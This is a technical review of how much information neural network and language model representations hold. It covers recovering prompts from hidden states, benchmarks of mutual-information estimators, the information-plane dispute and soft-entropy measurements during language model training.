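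This test is fairly easy because randomly sampled prompts usually differ in many places. For a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. They again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B, among more than 343 billion pairs per model. But these pairs differ in the final token, which feeds directly into the measured state, so a single changed word early in a long prompt is probably harder to detect.

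### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact prompt from hidden states. It needs the model's weights and one layer's hidden states at every position in the prompt. In a decoder-only transformer, the state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t. SIPIT starts at the first position, tries tokens from the vocabulary, and keeps the one that reproduces the observed state. It then does the same at the second position with the first token fixed, and so on.

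GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered all of 100 such prompts in 28 seconds each on average, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT also works with noisy states if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position.

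The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but SIPIT does not recover the prompt from that state. It checks one token at a time, which requires the earlier states. Without them, a search would have to test whole prompts, and there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tests another search method on GPT-2 Small, also using the states at every position. At each position, the method adjusts a continuous vector in place of the token's embedding until the model's state matches the observed one, then searches for a real token near that vector. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps.

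On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate version of the continuous method took 30.6 seconds and recovered 96%. SIPIT's full recovery shows that the information was there, so the continuous method's failures came from its search. Most of them involved common words such as "the" and "and", whose embeddings have many close neighbours, while names and digits rarely failed. Słowikowski and Majewski could also detect a wrong recovery without seeing the original text, because a wrong token does not reproduce the observed state.

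### Finite precision

Real computers round every number, so some prompts must produce the same state. A state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that allows 2^65,536 different states. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or 17 bits per token, so there are more sequences of 3,900 tokens than there are states. Almost all of these sequences are gibberish, so we can't tell from this count whether any realistic prompts share a state.

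The injectivity theorem rules out exact equality between states computed with real numbers, but it sets no minimum distance, and some simple sequences produce states that are very close. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the last-token states of a sequence and of the same sequence with its final token repeated become arbitrarily close as the length grows. The difference eventually becomes too small for floating-point numbers to represent. The paper also measures this effect in Gemma 7B.

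Von Strauss shows how much rounding a set of states can tolerate. Let m be the smallest distance between any two of them, and let d be the number of coordinates. Rounding every coordinate to a grid of width δ moves a state by at most √d·δ/2, so no two states can merge if

δ < m/√d

For the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with m = 0.620 and √d = 64, any grid finer than 0.0097 keeps the prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues sampled distinct. For the first layer, the threshold is 0.000016.

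In von Strauss's tests on prompts from web text and film reviews, no states collided at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights. The two results are compatible because rounding the weights gives a slightly different network that still computes its activations at higher precision, whereas rounding the activations can merge states directly.

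Two states can also remain distinct but too close for later layers to separate, and mutual information still counts them as fully distinguishable. *TIDE* (2026) finds that some pairs of tokens, especially numbers, have nearby states through most of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A layer needs a slope of at least 1,000 between two states to move them from 0.001 apart to 1 apart, and a slope that steep also magnifies rounding errors. *TIDE* gives a bound showing that no feed-forward layer, however wide, can separate such a pair without destabilising other inputs.

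### Ways to make the information finite

Researchers can get a finite value by binning activations or adding noise to them, but the value then depends on the bin width or the noise level. For example, if a neuron outputs its input unchanged, T = X, and X is Gaussian with variance 1, the information is about ½ log₂(2πe) − log₂ w bits with bins of width w. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it is ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits.

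| Bin width w, or noise level σ | Information with bins | Information with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 0.01 | 8.7 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.001 | 12.0 bits | 10.0 bits |

Without bins or noise, the information is infinite. Rescaling the neuron's output from X to 10X raises its information at a noise level of 0.1 from 3.3 to 6.6 bits. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's incoming weights and biases by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises the measured information without changing what the network computes.

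The noise level can determine whether information rises or falls during training. Goldfeld and colleagues train one tanh neuron to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. Without noise, the neuron carries 2 bits whenever its weight isn't zero. With noise of 0.01, the information first rises as the four outputs move apart, then falls towards 0.81 bits as the growing weight pushes the three outputs of the first class together near −1. With much more noise, those three outputs are never distinguishable, and the information only rises.

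Goldfeld and colleagues add noise inside the network during both training and measurement, so the information they estimate is a property of the network itself. A little noise barely affected their classifier of handwritten digits, which made 50 errors on average without noise, 51 with noise of 0.1 and 2,200 with noise of 0.5. Estimating the information still takes many samples. For a network with layers of at most ten neurons, their error bound required 4 billion, but they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

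Other researchers keep the network deterministic and add noise or binning only when they measure mutual information. Geiger (2020) explains in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that the resulting estimates need not satisfy the data processing inequality. The next layer receives the exact activations, not the binned ones, so it can spread out points that shared a bin and raise the estimate. Geiger concludes that such estimates often reflect geometry, specifically how tightly the representations cluster relative to the bin width or noise. Values from different estimators are therefore not directly comparable.

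Binning can also leave the result as uninformative as before. Goldfeld and colleagues recorded only whether each activation in their digit classifier was positive. The entropy of the resulting patterns was still about 9.21 nats, or ln 10,000, at every layer and throughout training. A layer of 128 neurons has 2^128 possible patterns, so two of the 10,000 images almost never share one.

Some networks round their own activations, so the bins are part of the network rather than chosen by the researcher. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) uses such quantised networks to compute mutual information exactly. Quantising only the weights isn't enough when the input is continuous, because a tanh neuron with rounded weights still has a continuous output. A classifier's chosen class also carries finite information, at most 10 bits for 1,000 classes, but we can learn little from it about the earlier layers.

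Dropout, a common training method that randomly disturbs activations, makes the mutual information finite only in some forms. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, proved that the information stays infinite under the usual form, which switches neurons off at random. There is always some chance that every neuron stays on, and then the layer is as exact as it would be without dropout. Multiplying each activation by Gaussian noise makes the information finite, under mild conditions. Rescaling a layer doesn't change this finite value, because the noise scales with the activations, but the value depends on the noise level. Networks normally run without dropout after training, and the information is then infinite again.

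## Tests of estimators on data whose mutual information is known

Two estimators can give different values for the same network, and researchers can't tell from the network which is right. They therefore test estimators on data they have constructed so that the mutual information can be calculated.

### How to build data with a known answer

Most tests start from d independent pairs of Gaussian coordinates, one from X and one from Y, with correlation ρ within each pair. The mutual information between X and Y is then −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²), so researchers can choose d and ρ to get any dimension and any value. To make the test harder, they apply invertible maps to X and Y separately, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. Song and Ermon cube every coordinate of Y. Foresti and colleagues transform each coordinate so that it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They also train normalising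 flows, neural networks that compute invertible maps, to turn Gaussian points into shapes such as two interlocking half-moons.

Such maps change the distributions of X and Y separately but not the dependence between them (the copula). Testing other kinds of dependence requires other distributions. In one test, X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is X plus uniform noise between −ε and ε. For ε below 1/2, the mutual information is ε − ln(2ε), or 3.9 nats for ε = 0.01. Another test divides two independent Gaussians by the same random number. The results are uncorrelated but still share information, because an extreme value of one makes an extreme value of the other more likely.

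The mutual information between real images can also be known. If we pick one of ten digits at random and independently draw two handwritten examples of it, the images have only the digit in common, so by the data processing inequality they share at most H(digit). Anyone can read the digit from either image, so they also share at least that much. Their mutual information is therefore ln 10, or 2.3 nats. To get above 2.3 nats, Foresti and colleagues draw two correlated brightness levels with known mutual information and scale one image by each level. If each image determines its brightness level exactly, the images share as much information as the levels do.

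Pairing images by class makes a fairly easy test, because an estimator only has to recognise the class. The test also leaves out everything else that two real images might have in common.

### How the estimators work

The nearest-neighbour estimator KSG takes each sample (x, y) and finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. It then counts the samples within that distance in x alone (n_x) and in y alone (n_y), and averages

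ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(n_x) − ψ(n_y)

over all samples. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm. Suppose N is 1,000, k is 3, and both counts are 50. If X and Y were independent, 5% of the samples would be close in x and 5% of those would also be close in y, which makes 2.5 samples. That is about the 3 observed, and the formula gives roughly 0. If both counts are 10, independence would predict only 0.1 samples, and the formula gives 3.3 nats. A related estimator, WKL, uses neighbour distances to estimate the entropies of X, Y and the pair separately.

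Critic-based estimators, such as MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE and SMILE, learn to tell true pairs from randomly matched ones.

Density-based estimators fit models of the probabilities and insert them into the definition of mutual information. The difference-of-entropies estimator of McAllester and Stratos is one example. Some newer methods use normalising flows to make X and Y each approximately Gaussian, then apply the Gaussian formula. This can fail because two variables that are each Gaussian need not be jointly Gaussian. According to a bound cited by Foresti and colleagues, the model's mutual information differs from the true value by at most the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the model's, provided that the model's joint and marginal distributions are consistent with each other.

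Diffusion-based estimators use the same kind of network as image generators. MINDE gradually adds Gaussian noise to X and trains a network to estimate the score, which is the gradient of the log density and points towards more probable values. It learns one score for the noisy X alone, s(x), and one for the noisy X given Y, s(x|y). If Y carries no information about X, the two are identical. Otherwise

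I(X;Y) = ½ ∫ E‖s(X_t|Y) − s(X_t)‖² dt

where X_t is e^(−t/2) X plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 − e^(−t), and t runs from 0 to infinity.

For one Gaussian pair with correlation ρ, we can check this by hand. X_t always has variance 1, so s(x) = −x. Given Y, its variance is 1 − ρ²e^(−t). The mean squared difference between the scores is ρ²e^(−t) / (1 − ρ²e^(−t)), and half its integral over t is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), the known mutual information.

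MINDE's conditional version, MINDE-C, adds noise to X only, and its joint version, MINDE-J, models X and Y together. InfoBridge replaces the scores with drifts, the average directions in which two random processes move, one built from true pairs and the other from randomly matched ones. Its formula is exact if the network learns the drifts exactly. *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) applies bridges to discrete variables. In its tests with 10,000 training samples, the new estimator stayed accurate as the number of dimensions and categories grew, while other neural estimators began to fail very early. The low-dimensional tests had a simple structure, in which the total information was a sum over independent pairs of coordinates.

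### A test at 106 nats

McAllester and Stratos compared estimators on 128 independent Gaussian pairs. They trained each for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 samples. The estimates, in nats, were:

| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| Donsker–Varadhan bound | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
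| Difference of entropies | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE had reached its ceiling of ln 128. For every estimator, McAllester and Stratos chose the hyperparameters, such as learning rate and network size, that brought the final estimate closest to the true value. This tuning requires knowing the true value, so the table shows each method at its best. They add that MINE, NWJ and the Donsker–Varadhan bound were highly unstable at large values and often produced completely wrong estimates.

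The difference of entropies also had an advantage here, because both its models and the data were Gaussian. But it still gave 104.16 with logistic distributions, which are the wrong shape for these data, probably because the errors in its two entropies cancelled. Training used 384,000 samples, too few for any method to guarantee more than 30.7 nats.

They also applied the estimator to pairs of related news articles and got 120 bits, a little over twice their estimate for translated sentences. The articles average nearly 300 words and the sentences about 20, so the translations share far more information per word. When they re-paired the articles at random, the estimate was −2.4 bits, close to the correct value of zero. Random re-pairing is a useful control because the correct value is known for any dataset, but it only tests the estimator at zero, so an estimator that reported half of every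 true value would pass.

### The 2026 benchmark

Foresti and colleagues published a much broader comparison in July 2026. It covers two nearest-neighbour estimators, three critic-based ones and both versions of MINDE. One set of tests starts from a known dependence and varies the amount of information, the number of dimensions and the shapes of X and Y. The other starts from real images and adds a known dependence. The main synthetic tests use values from 0 to 10 nats in one to three dimensions, and further tests go up to 64 dimensions. Here are average estimates in nats over ten runs with 100,000 training samples:

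| Estimator | Gaussian, 1 dimension, true value 2 | Gaussian, 4 dimensions, true value 8 | Gaussian, 64 dimensions, true value 128 | Uniform, 64 dimensions, true value 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 2.00 | 7.38 | 4.95 | 4.50 |
| WKL | 2.00 | 8.23 | 60.73 | 10.06 |
| InfoNCE | 1.80 | 5.95 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| MINE | 1.98 | 6.66 | 9.51 | 9.21 |
| NWJ | 1.97 | 5.71 | 5.84 | 5.87 |
| MINDE-C | 1.97 | 7.81 | 99.58 | 50.08 |
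| MINDE-J | 1.97 | 7.82 | 103.14 | 30.91 |

No family of estimators was best on every test. In one or two dimensions, the nearest-neighbour estimators were the most accurate and needed the least computation. At high values, the critic-based estimators failed. InfoNCE stopped at 6.24 nats, the ceiling for a batch of 512, and MINE never averaged more than 10. More data hardly helped. On the four-dimensional Gaussian test, InfoNCE gave 5.80 nats with 1,000 samples and 5.95 with 100,000. KSG was worse for ranking variables at high values, because its average estimate fell from 8.93 to 4.95 nats as the true value on the Gaussian test rose from 16 to 128.

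Only MINDE came close to the true value of 128 nats with any consistency, and only on Gaussian data. The uniform data are the Gaussian data after an invertible map, so their mutual information is identical, but MINDE-C's estimate fell by half. On a third distribution with the same true value, MINDE-J gave 288 nats. WKL varied so much between runs that its average means little, with a standard deviation of 24 nats on the 64-dimensional Gaussian test.

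MINDE also needs many samples. On the four-dimensional Gaussian test, where the true value is 8 nats, MINDE-C gave 360 nats with 100 samples, 29 with 1,000 and 8.1 with 10,000. InfoNCE gave 5.1 with 100 samples. A researcher with little data could therefore mistake MINDE's overestimate for a very strong dependence.

Every estimator also levelled off at high values in low dimensions, even for a single Gaussian pair, where we only need to estimate one correlation. Foresti and colleagues attribute this partly to numerical instability. An error Δρ in the correlation changes the mutual information by about

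ρ/(1 − ρ²) · Δρ

and 1/(1 − ρ²) equals e^(2I), so the error grows exponentially with the mutual information I. Single-precision arithmetic can't represent correlations much closer to 1 than about 1 − 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to 6.6 nats.

MINDE has a further problem when the dependence is nearly exact. Its network is never given data without noise, so it estimates the information that remains after a little noise is added. For a Gaussian pair with ρ = 1 − 10⁻⁹, the mutual information is 10.0 nats. Adding noise of variance 0.00001 to both variables reduces it to 5.4 nats.

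For the image tests, Foresti and colleagues made 50,000 pairs from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and gave the estimators the raw pixels. For pairs matched by digit, the true mutual information was 2.3 nats, and MINE was off by 0.40, MINDE-C by 0.51 and NWJ by 1.36. For pairs matched by brightness, the true value was 5 nats, and the errors were 2.30, 0.93 and 3.49, in the same order. KSG, WKL and InfoNCE exceeded the time limit on these images, and MINDE-J failed numerically.

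The estimators failed completely on raw pixels from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Foresti and colleagues then trained an image network to compress each photograph to 16 numbers. With these as input, KSG was off by at most 0.01 nats and the critics by at most 0.03, for true values up to 2.3, while WKL returned zero every time. With 512 numbers instead of 16, KSG again exceeded the time limit, but the critics' errors stayed at or below 0.05. A critic should in principle learn to ignore irrelevant pixels by itself, but the critics did much better when another network had already removed them.

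### Compressing the data first

Compression can only lose information about the other variable, so the difficulty is choosing what to keep. Suppose X and Y each have thousands of independent coordinates, and only one coordinate of X depends on one of Y. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, has no reason to preserve that coordinate if it sees only X. Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, therefore train the compressed version of each variable to predict both variables. If Z is the compressed version of Y, the information lost is

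I(X;Y) − I(X;Z) = h(X|Z) − h(X|Y)

The last term doesn't depend on the compression, so the best Z has the smallest h(X|Z), and the error in predicting X from Z gives an upper bound on it. The method compresses each variable to eight numbers using half the samples, then applies KSG to the other half.

Tests of a new estimator used Gaussian data with up to 5,000 dimensions, of which only one to nine were correlated. With 2,000 samples, existing estimators failed almost completely above 100 dimensions, while the new one stayed accurate when few dimensions were correlated. It was the most accurate in 83% of the settings. With a single correlated dimension carrying 1 bit, it needed at most 4,000 samples to come within 0.1 bits at every total dimension up to 50. Even with 10,000 samples, KSG failed from 13 dimensions upward, MINE from 25 and InfoNCE from 37. The new estimator lost its advantage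 when every dimension was correlated.

Gowri and colleagues also built tests from neural network representations. They took 1,024-dimensional vectors that a protein language model computes for protein sequences, and paired them through correlated labels so that the true mutual information lay between 0 and 1 bit. The critic-based estimators almost always returned about zero. KSG ranked the datasets well, but its values were too low, and by a different amount than in a similar test on handwritten digits, so one constant factor can't correct them. The new method stayed close to the true values in both tests.

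They then used the method on real pairs of interacting proteins, whose true mutual information is unknown. It estimated 2.8 bits for pairs of signalling molecules and their receptors, and about zero after shuffling. As a separate check, they showed that the compressed representations predicted interactions between held-out proteins better than chance. This contradicts the result from MINE, which had indicated that the proteins in each pair were independent.

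*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* argues that the number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the shared structure, not of the data. Its tests use 500-dimensional X and Y, generated by passing pairs of correlated hidden variables through fixed random networks. When 10 pairs carried a total of 4 bits, InfoNCE recovered the value almost exactly from 256 samples. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 pairs, it recovered only part of them, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs, each carrying 0.008 bits, the estimate stayed far too low.

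The paper gives a procedure for detecting such failures. Training stops when the estimate on held-out data peaks, because after that the critic is memorising its training samples. The researcher then splits the data into two parts, three parts and so on, estimates the mutual information within each part, and plots the estimates against the number of parts. If they lie on a straight line, extending the line to zero parts approximates the result for unlimited data. If the line bends, the researcher should report that estimation failed. On 16,384 pairs of distorted digits with a true value of 3.3 bits, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. A straight line doesn't prove that the estimate is right, because a critic that is too simple can miss the same information at every sample size.

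Estimates for photographs needed more data. For noisy CIFAR-10 images, estimates from a network trained from scratch were still rising at about 100,000 samples. With a pretrained image network, they settled quickly at around 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten classes. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, they settled at about 4 bits, well below the maximum of 6.6. The paper attributes this to similarity between the classes, but the estimate would also be lower if the pretrained network discarded information.

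### Self-consistency tests

Song and Ermon proposed three tests that can be run without knowing the true mutual information, because any correct measure of it must pass them. The estimate should be zero for independent variables. It shouldn't rise when we process a variable, or when we add a processed copy of a variable that is already present. The estimate for two independent draws of a pair of variables, taken together, should be twice the estimate for one.

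The tests use images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. X is an image, and Y is the same image with only the top rows visible. In the data-processing test, the estimator receives two copies of X, together with Y and a version of Y with three more rows hidden. The additions contain no new information, so the estimate should be the same as for X and Y alone. In the additivity test, the estimator receives two unrelated images and the top rows of each, and the estimate should double.

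None of the estimators passed every test. InfoNCE and SMILE did well on independence and data processing, but MINE failed data processing on MNIST. All three failed additivity unless only a few rows were visible. With many rows visible, two images gave about the same estimate as one. We would expect this from InfoNCE when a single image brings the estimate close to its ceiling. A density-based estimator gave almost exactly twice the estimate for two images as for one, but it did not return zero for independent variables, and it failed data processing on CIFAR-10.

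An estimator that fails any of these tests is wrong, at least on that kind of data. But one that always returned half the true value would pass them all, so passing is little evidence that an estimate is the right size.

### From test data to a network's representations

These results support estimates of a representation's information about a label better than estimates of its information about an input. Information about a label is at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is within the range where several estimators work, and the tests that pair images by class involve a similar task. Information about an input is usually larger, and may be infinite. Nearly all the successful tests involve less than about 10 nats, and the exceptions mostly involve Gaussian data. KSG and MINDE also have known weaknesses when the dependence is nearly exact.

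Methods that compress the variables first assume that the information they share has a low-dimensional description. That may well be true when the information is about the class of an image or one property of a sentence. It probably isn't true of a hidden state's information about a whole prompt, because each word adds different information. Compressing each variable to eight numbers might then lose most of it.

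Comparing estimates to find which layer holds more information is also unreliable, because each layer transforms its input, and the benchmark shows that an invertible transformation alone can halve an estimate.

Simple counting also fails on small layers. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) tests it on vectors of independent binary units, where the true entropy is proportional to the number of units. With 1,000 samples, the estimate starts to fall below the true value at about eight units and eventually levels off at 10 bits.

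Researchers can make the test more relevant by matching it to the network they want to study. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026) does this for two protein language models, whose representations have 5,120 and 4,096 dimensions. In spaces of the same sizes, it hides a single Gaussian signal of strength g in one direction and adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every direction, so the true mutual information is ½ ln(1 + g²). The test uses 7,352 training examples, the same number as the real measurement. If an estimator fails to find the signal at both sizes, the paper counts this as evidence against the estimator at those dimensions and that sample size, not as evidence about the protein models. Success would be weaker evidence, because real representations may spread their information over many directions and encode it in ways that are harder to detect.

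## Measurements on trained networks, from small classifiers to language models

Researchers measured mutual information in trained networks before most of these tests existed. The first influential measurements started a dispute over whether networks discard information about their inputs as they train. Later work on language models has revived the question with new estimators.

### The information-plane dispute

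Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby set out to test the information bottleneck theory, which Tishby and two colleagues had introduced in 1999. According to this theory, a good representation T keeps what helps to predict the label Y and drops everything else about the input X. It makes

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

as small as possible, where β sets how much label information is worth. The "information plane" is a plot with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point, and the point moves as the network trains.

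Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a network to sort the 4,096 patterns of 12 bits into two classes. The labels were slightly random, so the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about the label. The layers had between 2 and 12 neurons and used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. The researchers trained 50 copies from different random initial weights, each on a random 85% of the patterns. They then grouped the activations into 30 bins to estimate each layer's mutual information with the input and with the label.

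For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers' information about the label rose. Then, in a second phase lasting thousands of epochs, their information about the input fell. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this fall to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small batch of examples. After about 350 epochs, the variation in the gradients between batches exceeded their average size, so the weights moved almost at random. They argued that this movement erased details of the input that weren't needed to predict the label, and believed it was largely why deep networks don't overfit. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the second phase also removed information about the label.

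Saxe and colleagues challenged most of this account in 2018. According to Geiger's review, they found that information fell in tanh networks but not in ReLU networks, and two other estimators gave the same result. Information also fell when they computed every gradient from the whole training set, which removes the noise that was supposed to cause the fall. One tanh network lost information while overfitting badly, and a deep linear network generalised well without losing any.

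The activation function affects the measured information because the bins have a fixed width. As the weights grow, tanh neurons saturate, meaning their outputs cluster near −1 and 1. With three saturated neurons, each input's activations lie near one of the eight corners of a cube. If each corner falls in one bin, the measured information can't exceed 3 bits, even though the exact activations still distinguish all 4,096 inputs, so the true value is still 12 bits. ReLU has no upper limit, so growing weights spread its activations over more bins and the measured information rises.

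Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the experiment on a network in which every neuron adds Gaussian noise, here with a standard deviation of 0.005, so that the information can change. They plotted the activations of the fifth layer, which has three neurons, at several stages of training. At first the points for different inputs moved apart and the information rose. Around epoch 80 the points began to form clusters, mostly of inputs from the same class. The noise then made neighbouring points hard to tell apart, and the information fell. It fell further as the neurons saturated and the clusters moved into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations.

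They then trained the same network with a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stops most neurons from saturating. Tight clusters no longer formed, and the fall disappeared apart from small fluctuations early on. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it. In the network trained without the penalty, the test loss started to rise at about epoch 3,200, while layers 4 and 5 were losing information. So in this example the network didn't need compression to generalise, and compression didn't prevent overfitting.

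Information can also fall without saturation. A version of the network with no activation function lost information because its layers projected the data into fewer dimensions and formed clusters there. More noise nearly removed the fall in information in the tanh network, as it did for the single neuron described earlier, although the points still clustered.

When Goldfeld and colleagues binned the activations of their noisy networks, the binned estimates rose and fell with the mutual information. They concluded that the earlier experiments on deterministic networks had been tracking clustering. Binning does not reveal clustering in the wide layers of their digit classifier, so they measured distances between activations instead. After one epoch, activations in the two fully connected layers were already closer together for images of the same digit than for images of different digits.

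Geiger reviewed 20 studies and found that geometry could explain most of the compression they reported, even though they used different estimators. For example, with 512 inputs from four equally common classes, the binned estimate of I(X;T) is 9 bits if every input falls in its own bin, 2 bits if each class has its own bin, and 0 if all the inputs fall in the same bin. Estimators that add noise or measure nearest-neighbour distances are also sensitive to scale and clustering.

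The studies that used trained models as estimators are hard to reconcile. Jónsson and colleagues applied MINE to the image classifier VGG16 and found compression in the deep layers, with little or none in the early ones. Darlow and Storkey used an image generator to estimate the information in another classifier, and found that the early layers compressed more. Elad and colleagues used MINE with added noise on a smaller network and found no compression unless they penalised large weights. Geiger argues that results from different estimators can't really contradict each other, because the estimators measure different things under the same name.

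In a few networks the plots do show information, because the activations are random or take only a few values. Nguyen and Choi trained a network on Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's data. Each neuron switched on with a probability that depended on its input, so they could compute the information exactly. Both I(X;T) and I(T;Y) rose throughout training, and I(X;T) didn't fall even when the training objective rewarded compression.

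Geiger concludes that when I(X;T) falls on these plots, the representations have usually clustered or shrunk, and that neither effect seems necessary or sufficient for good generalisation. He still considers the plots a useful summary of a layer's geometry if readers take the estimator into account.

### Compressing the data to reach a larger network

Goldfeld and colleagues could estimate the information only in narrow layers. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate it in wider layers by compressing the data first. Their network classifies handwritten digits with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and they multiplied each layer's activations by random noise to make the information finite. They compressed each image to four numbers with an autoencoder, and each layer's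 activations to four numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance. They then estimated the information between the two compressed versions with WKL, a nearest-neighbour estimator.

They first checked the method on synthetic images of rectangles and blurred spots, which are fully determined by two to four hidden parameters. With 5,000 samples, the estimates stayed close to the known values. On the digit classifier, they found no clear, long compression phase. The estimates rose and fell several times during training, and how many times varied between layers. The first fall coincided with a faster drop in the training loss.

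The result depends on what the compression keeps, and Butakov and colleagues prove that compression can lose any amount of information. PCA, for example, can drop a coordinate that varies little even if Y depends only on that coordinate. They also cite an estimate that the digit images vary in about 12 or 13 dimensions, so the four components that PCA kept probably leave out a good deal. A fall in one of their curves could simply mean that some details had moved out of those components.

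### Soft entropy in language models

Conklin and colleagues ask the same question about language models, whose layers are wider still. Sorting every activation into bins, as in the original method, would take too much memory. With 50 bins, for example, it would take 50 times as much as the activations themselves. They use an estimator called soft entropy instead, which Conklin had introduced in 2025. It has five steps:

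1. Scale each hidden state to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw 100 random directions and compute the cosine of the angle between the state and each of them.
3. Divide the cosines by a small constant ε and apply a softmax, which turns them into 100 positive weights that add up to 1. The directions closest to the state get most of the weight.
4. Average the weights over all the states in the sample and compute the entropy of the result.
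5. Compute the same entropy separately for each value of X (for instance, each token), average these entropies by frequency, and subtract the average from the result of step 4.

Dividing by log 100 gives a number between 0 and 1, which Conklin and colleagues average over the layers.

Suppose there are four directions and two equally common tokens. The states of one token put all their weight on the first direction, and the other token's states put all of theirs on the second. The average weights are then ½, ½, 0 and 0, with an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy for each token separately is zero, so the difference is 1 bit. Dividing by log₂ 4, or 2 bits, gives 0.5.

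The constant ε has to depend on the width of the model. Cosines between random directions in d dimensions are typically about 1/√d, so with a fixed ε, all 100 cosines in a wide model would be close to zero and the weights would be nearly equal. Conklin and colleagues set ε to roughly 1/√(2d ln 100), which shrinks at the same rate as the cosines and makes models of different widths more comparable.

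Suppose we pick one of the 100 directions at random, using a state's weights as the probabilities. Before dividing by log 100, the soft entropy estimator gives the mutual information between X and this pick in the sample. By the data processing inequality, the pick can't hold more information about X than the state does, and it can't hold more than log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The highest normalized value for single tokens among the finished models was 0.15, or about 1 bit.

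A language model can appear to compress its input even though, by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the true mutual information between prompt and state almost surely doesn't change during training. This is because soft entropy measures how much of that information remains at the resolution of 100 blurred directions. If the states of two tokens turn towards each other, the direction picked gives less information about which token produced the state, but the exact state still identifies the token.

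Most of the training results come from OLMo2, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from different stages of training. The sample was 10,000 passages of web text of up to 512 tokens each. X was the current token, alone or with up to three tokens before it, and Y was an equal number of tokens after it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the next token rose first. Then, as the model's prediction loss began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next one held steady. With three or four tokens of context, both quantities fell in this second phase.

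The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then fluctuated without settling into compression. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 behaved much like the small OLMo2, and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia was still gaining information late in training. Conklin and colleagues think Pythia was undertrained, with only about 7% as much training text as the OLMo2 models.

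They call a model's compression optimal when I(X;T) equals I(Y;T), so that everything a state retains about the preceding text is also informative about what follows. Because of the data processing inequality, they treat this as a limit no model can pass. But the inequality applies only if X is everything the state depends on. When X is just the current token, the state can also carry information from earlier tokens that helps predict the next one, so I(Y;T) can exceed I(X;T).

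Rare contexts cause another problem. If every context in the sample occurred only once, both before and after the current position, step 5 would average the entropies of single states for both X and Y. The two information estimates would then be equal for any model, trained or not. Conklin and colleagues found that models came closer to the supposed limit with longer contexts, and suggest that this is because training pushes models to represent tokens in context. Sparse data would also bring models closer to the limit. They consider contexts of up to three tokens reliable because those estimates begin to settle by 5,000 passages, but describe the four-token estimates as noisy.

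Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 open models from six families by their average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They report Spearman correlations, which measure how well two rankings agree:

| Quantity | Correlation with average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
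| Ratio of next-token to current-token information | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

For the last row, they gave the models prompts with two answers each, one that human raters had preferred and one they had rejected. X indicated which answer the model was processing. The correlation of 0.76 means that models whose states separated preferred from rejected answers more clearly also tended to score better.

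This result doesn't mean that adding preference information would make a model better. Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred answers in this dataset are often the more correct or more relevant ones. A capable model would probably distinguish them more clearly from the rejected answers and also do well on benchmarks. Models from the same family resemble each other, so the 47 models provide less evidence than 47 unrelated ones would.

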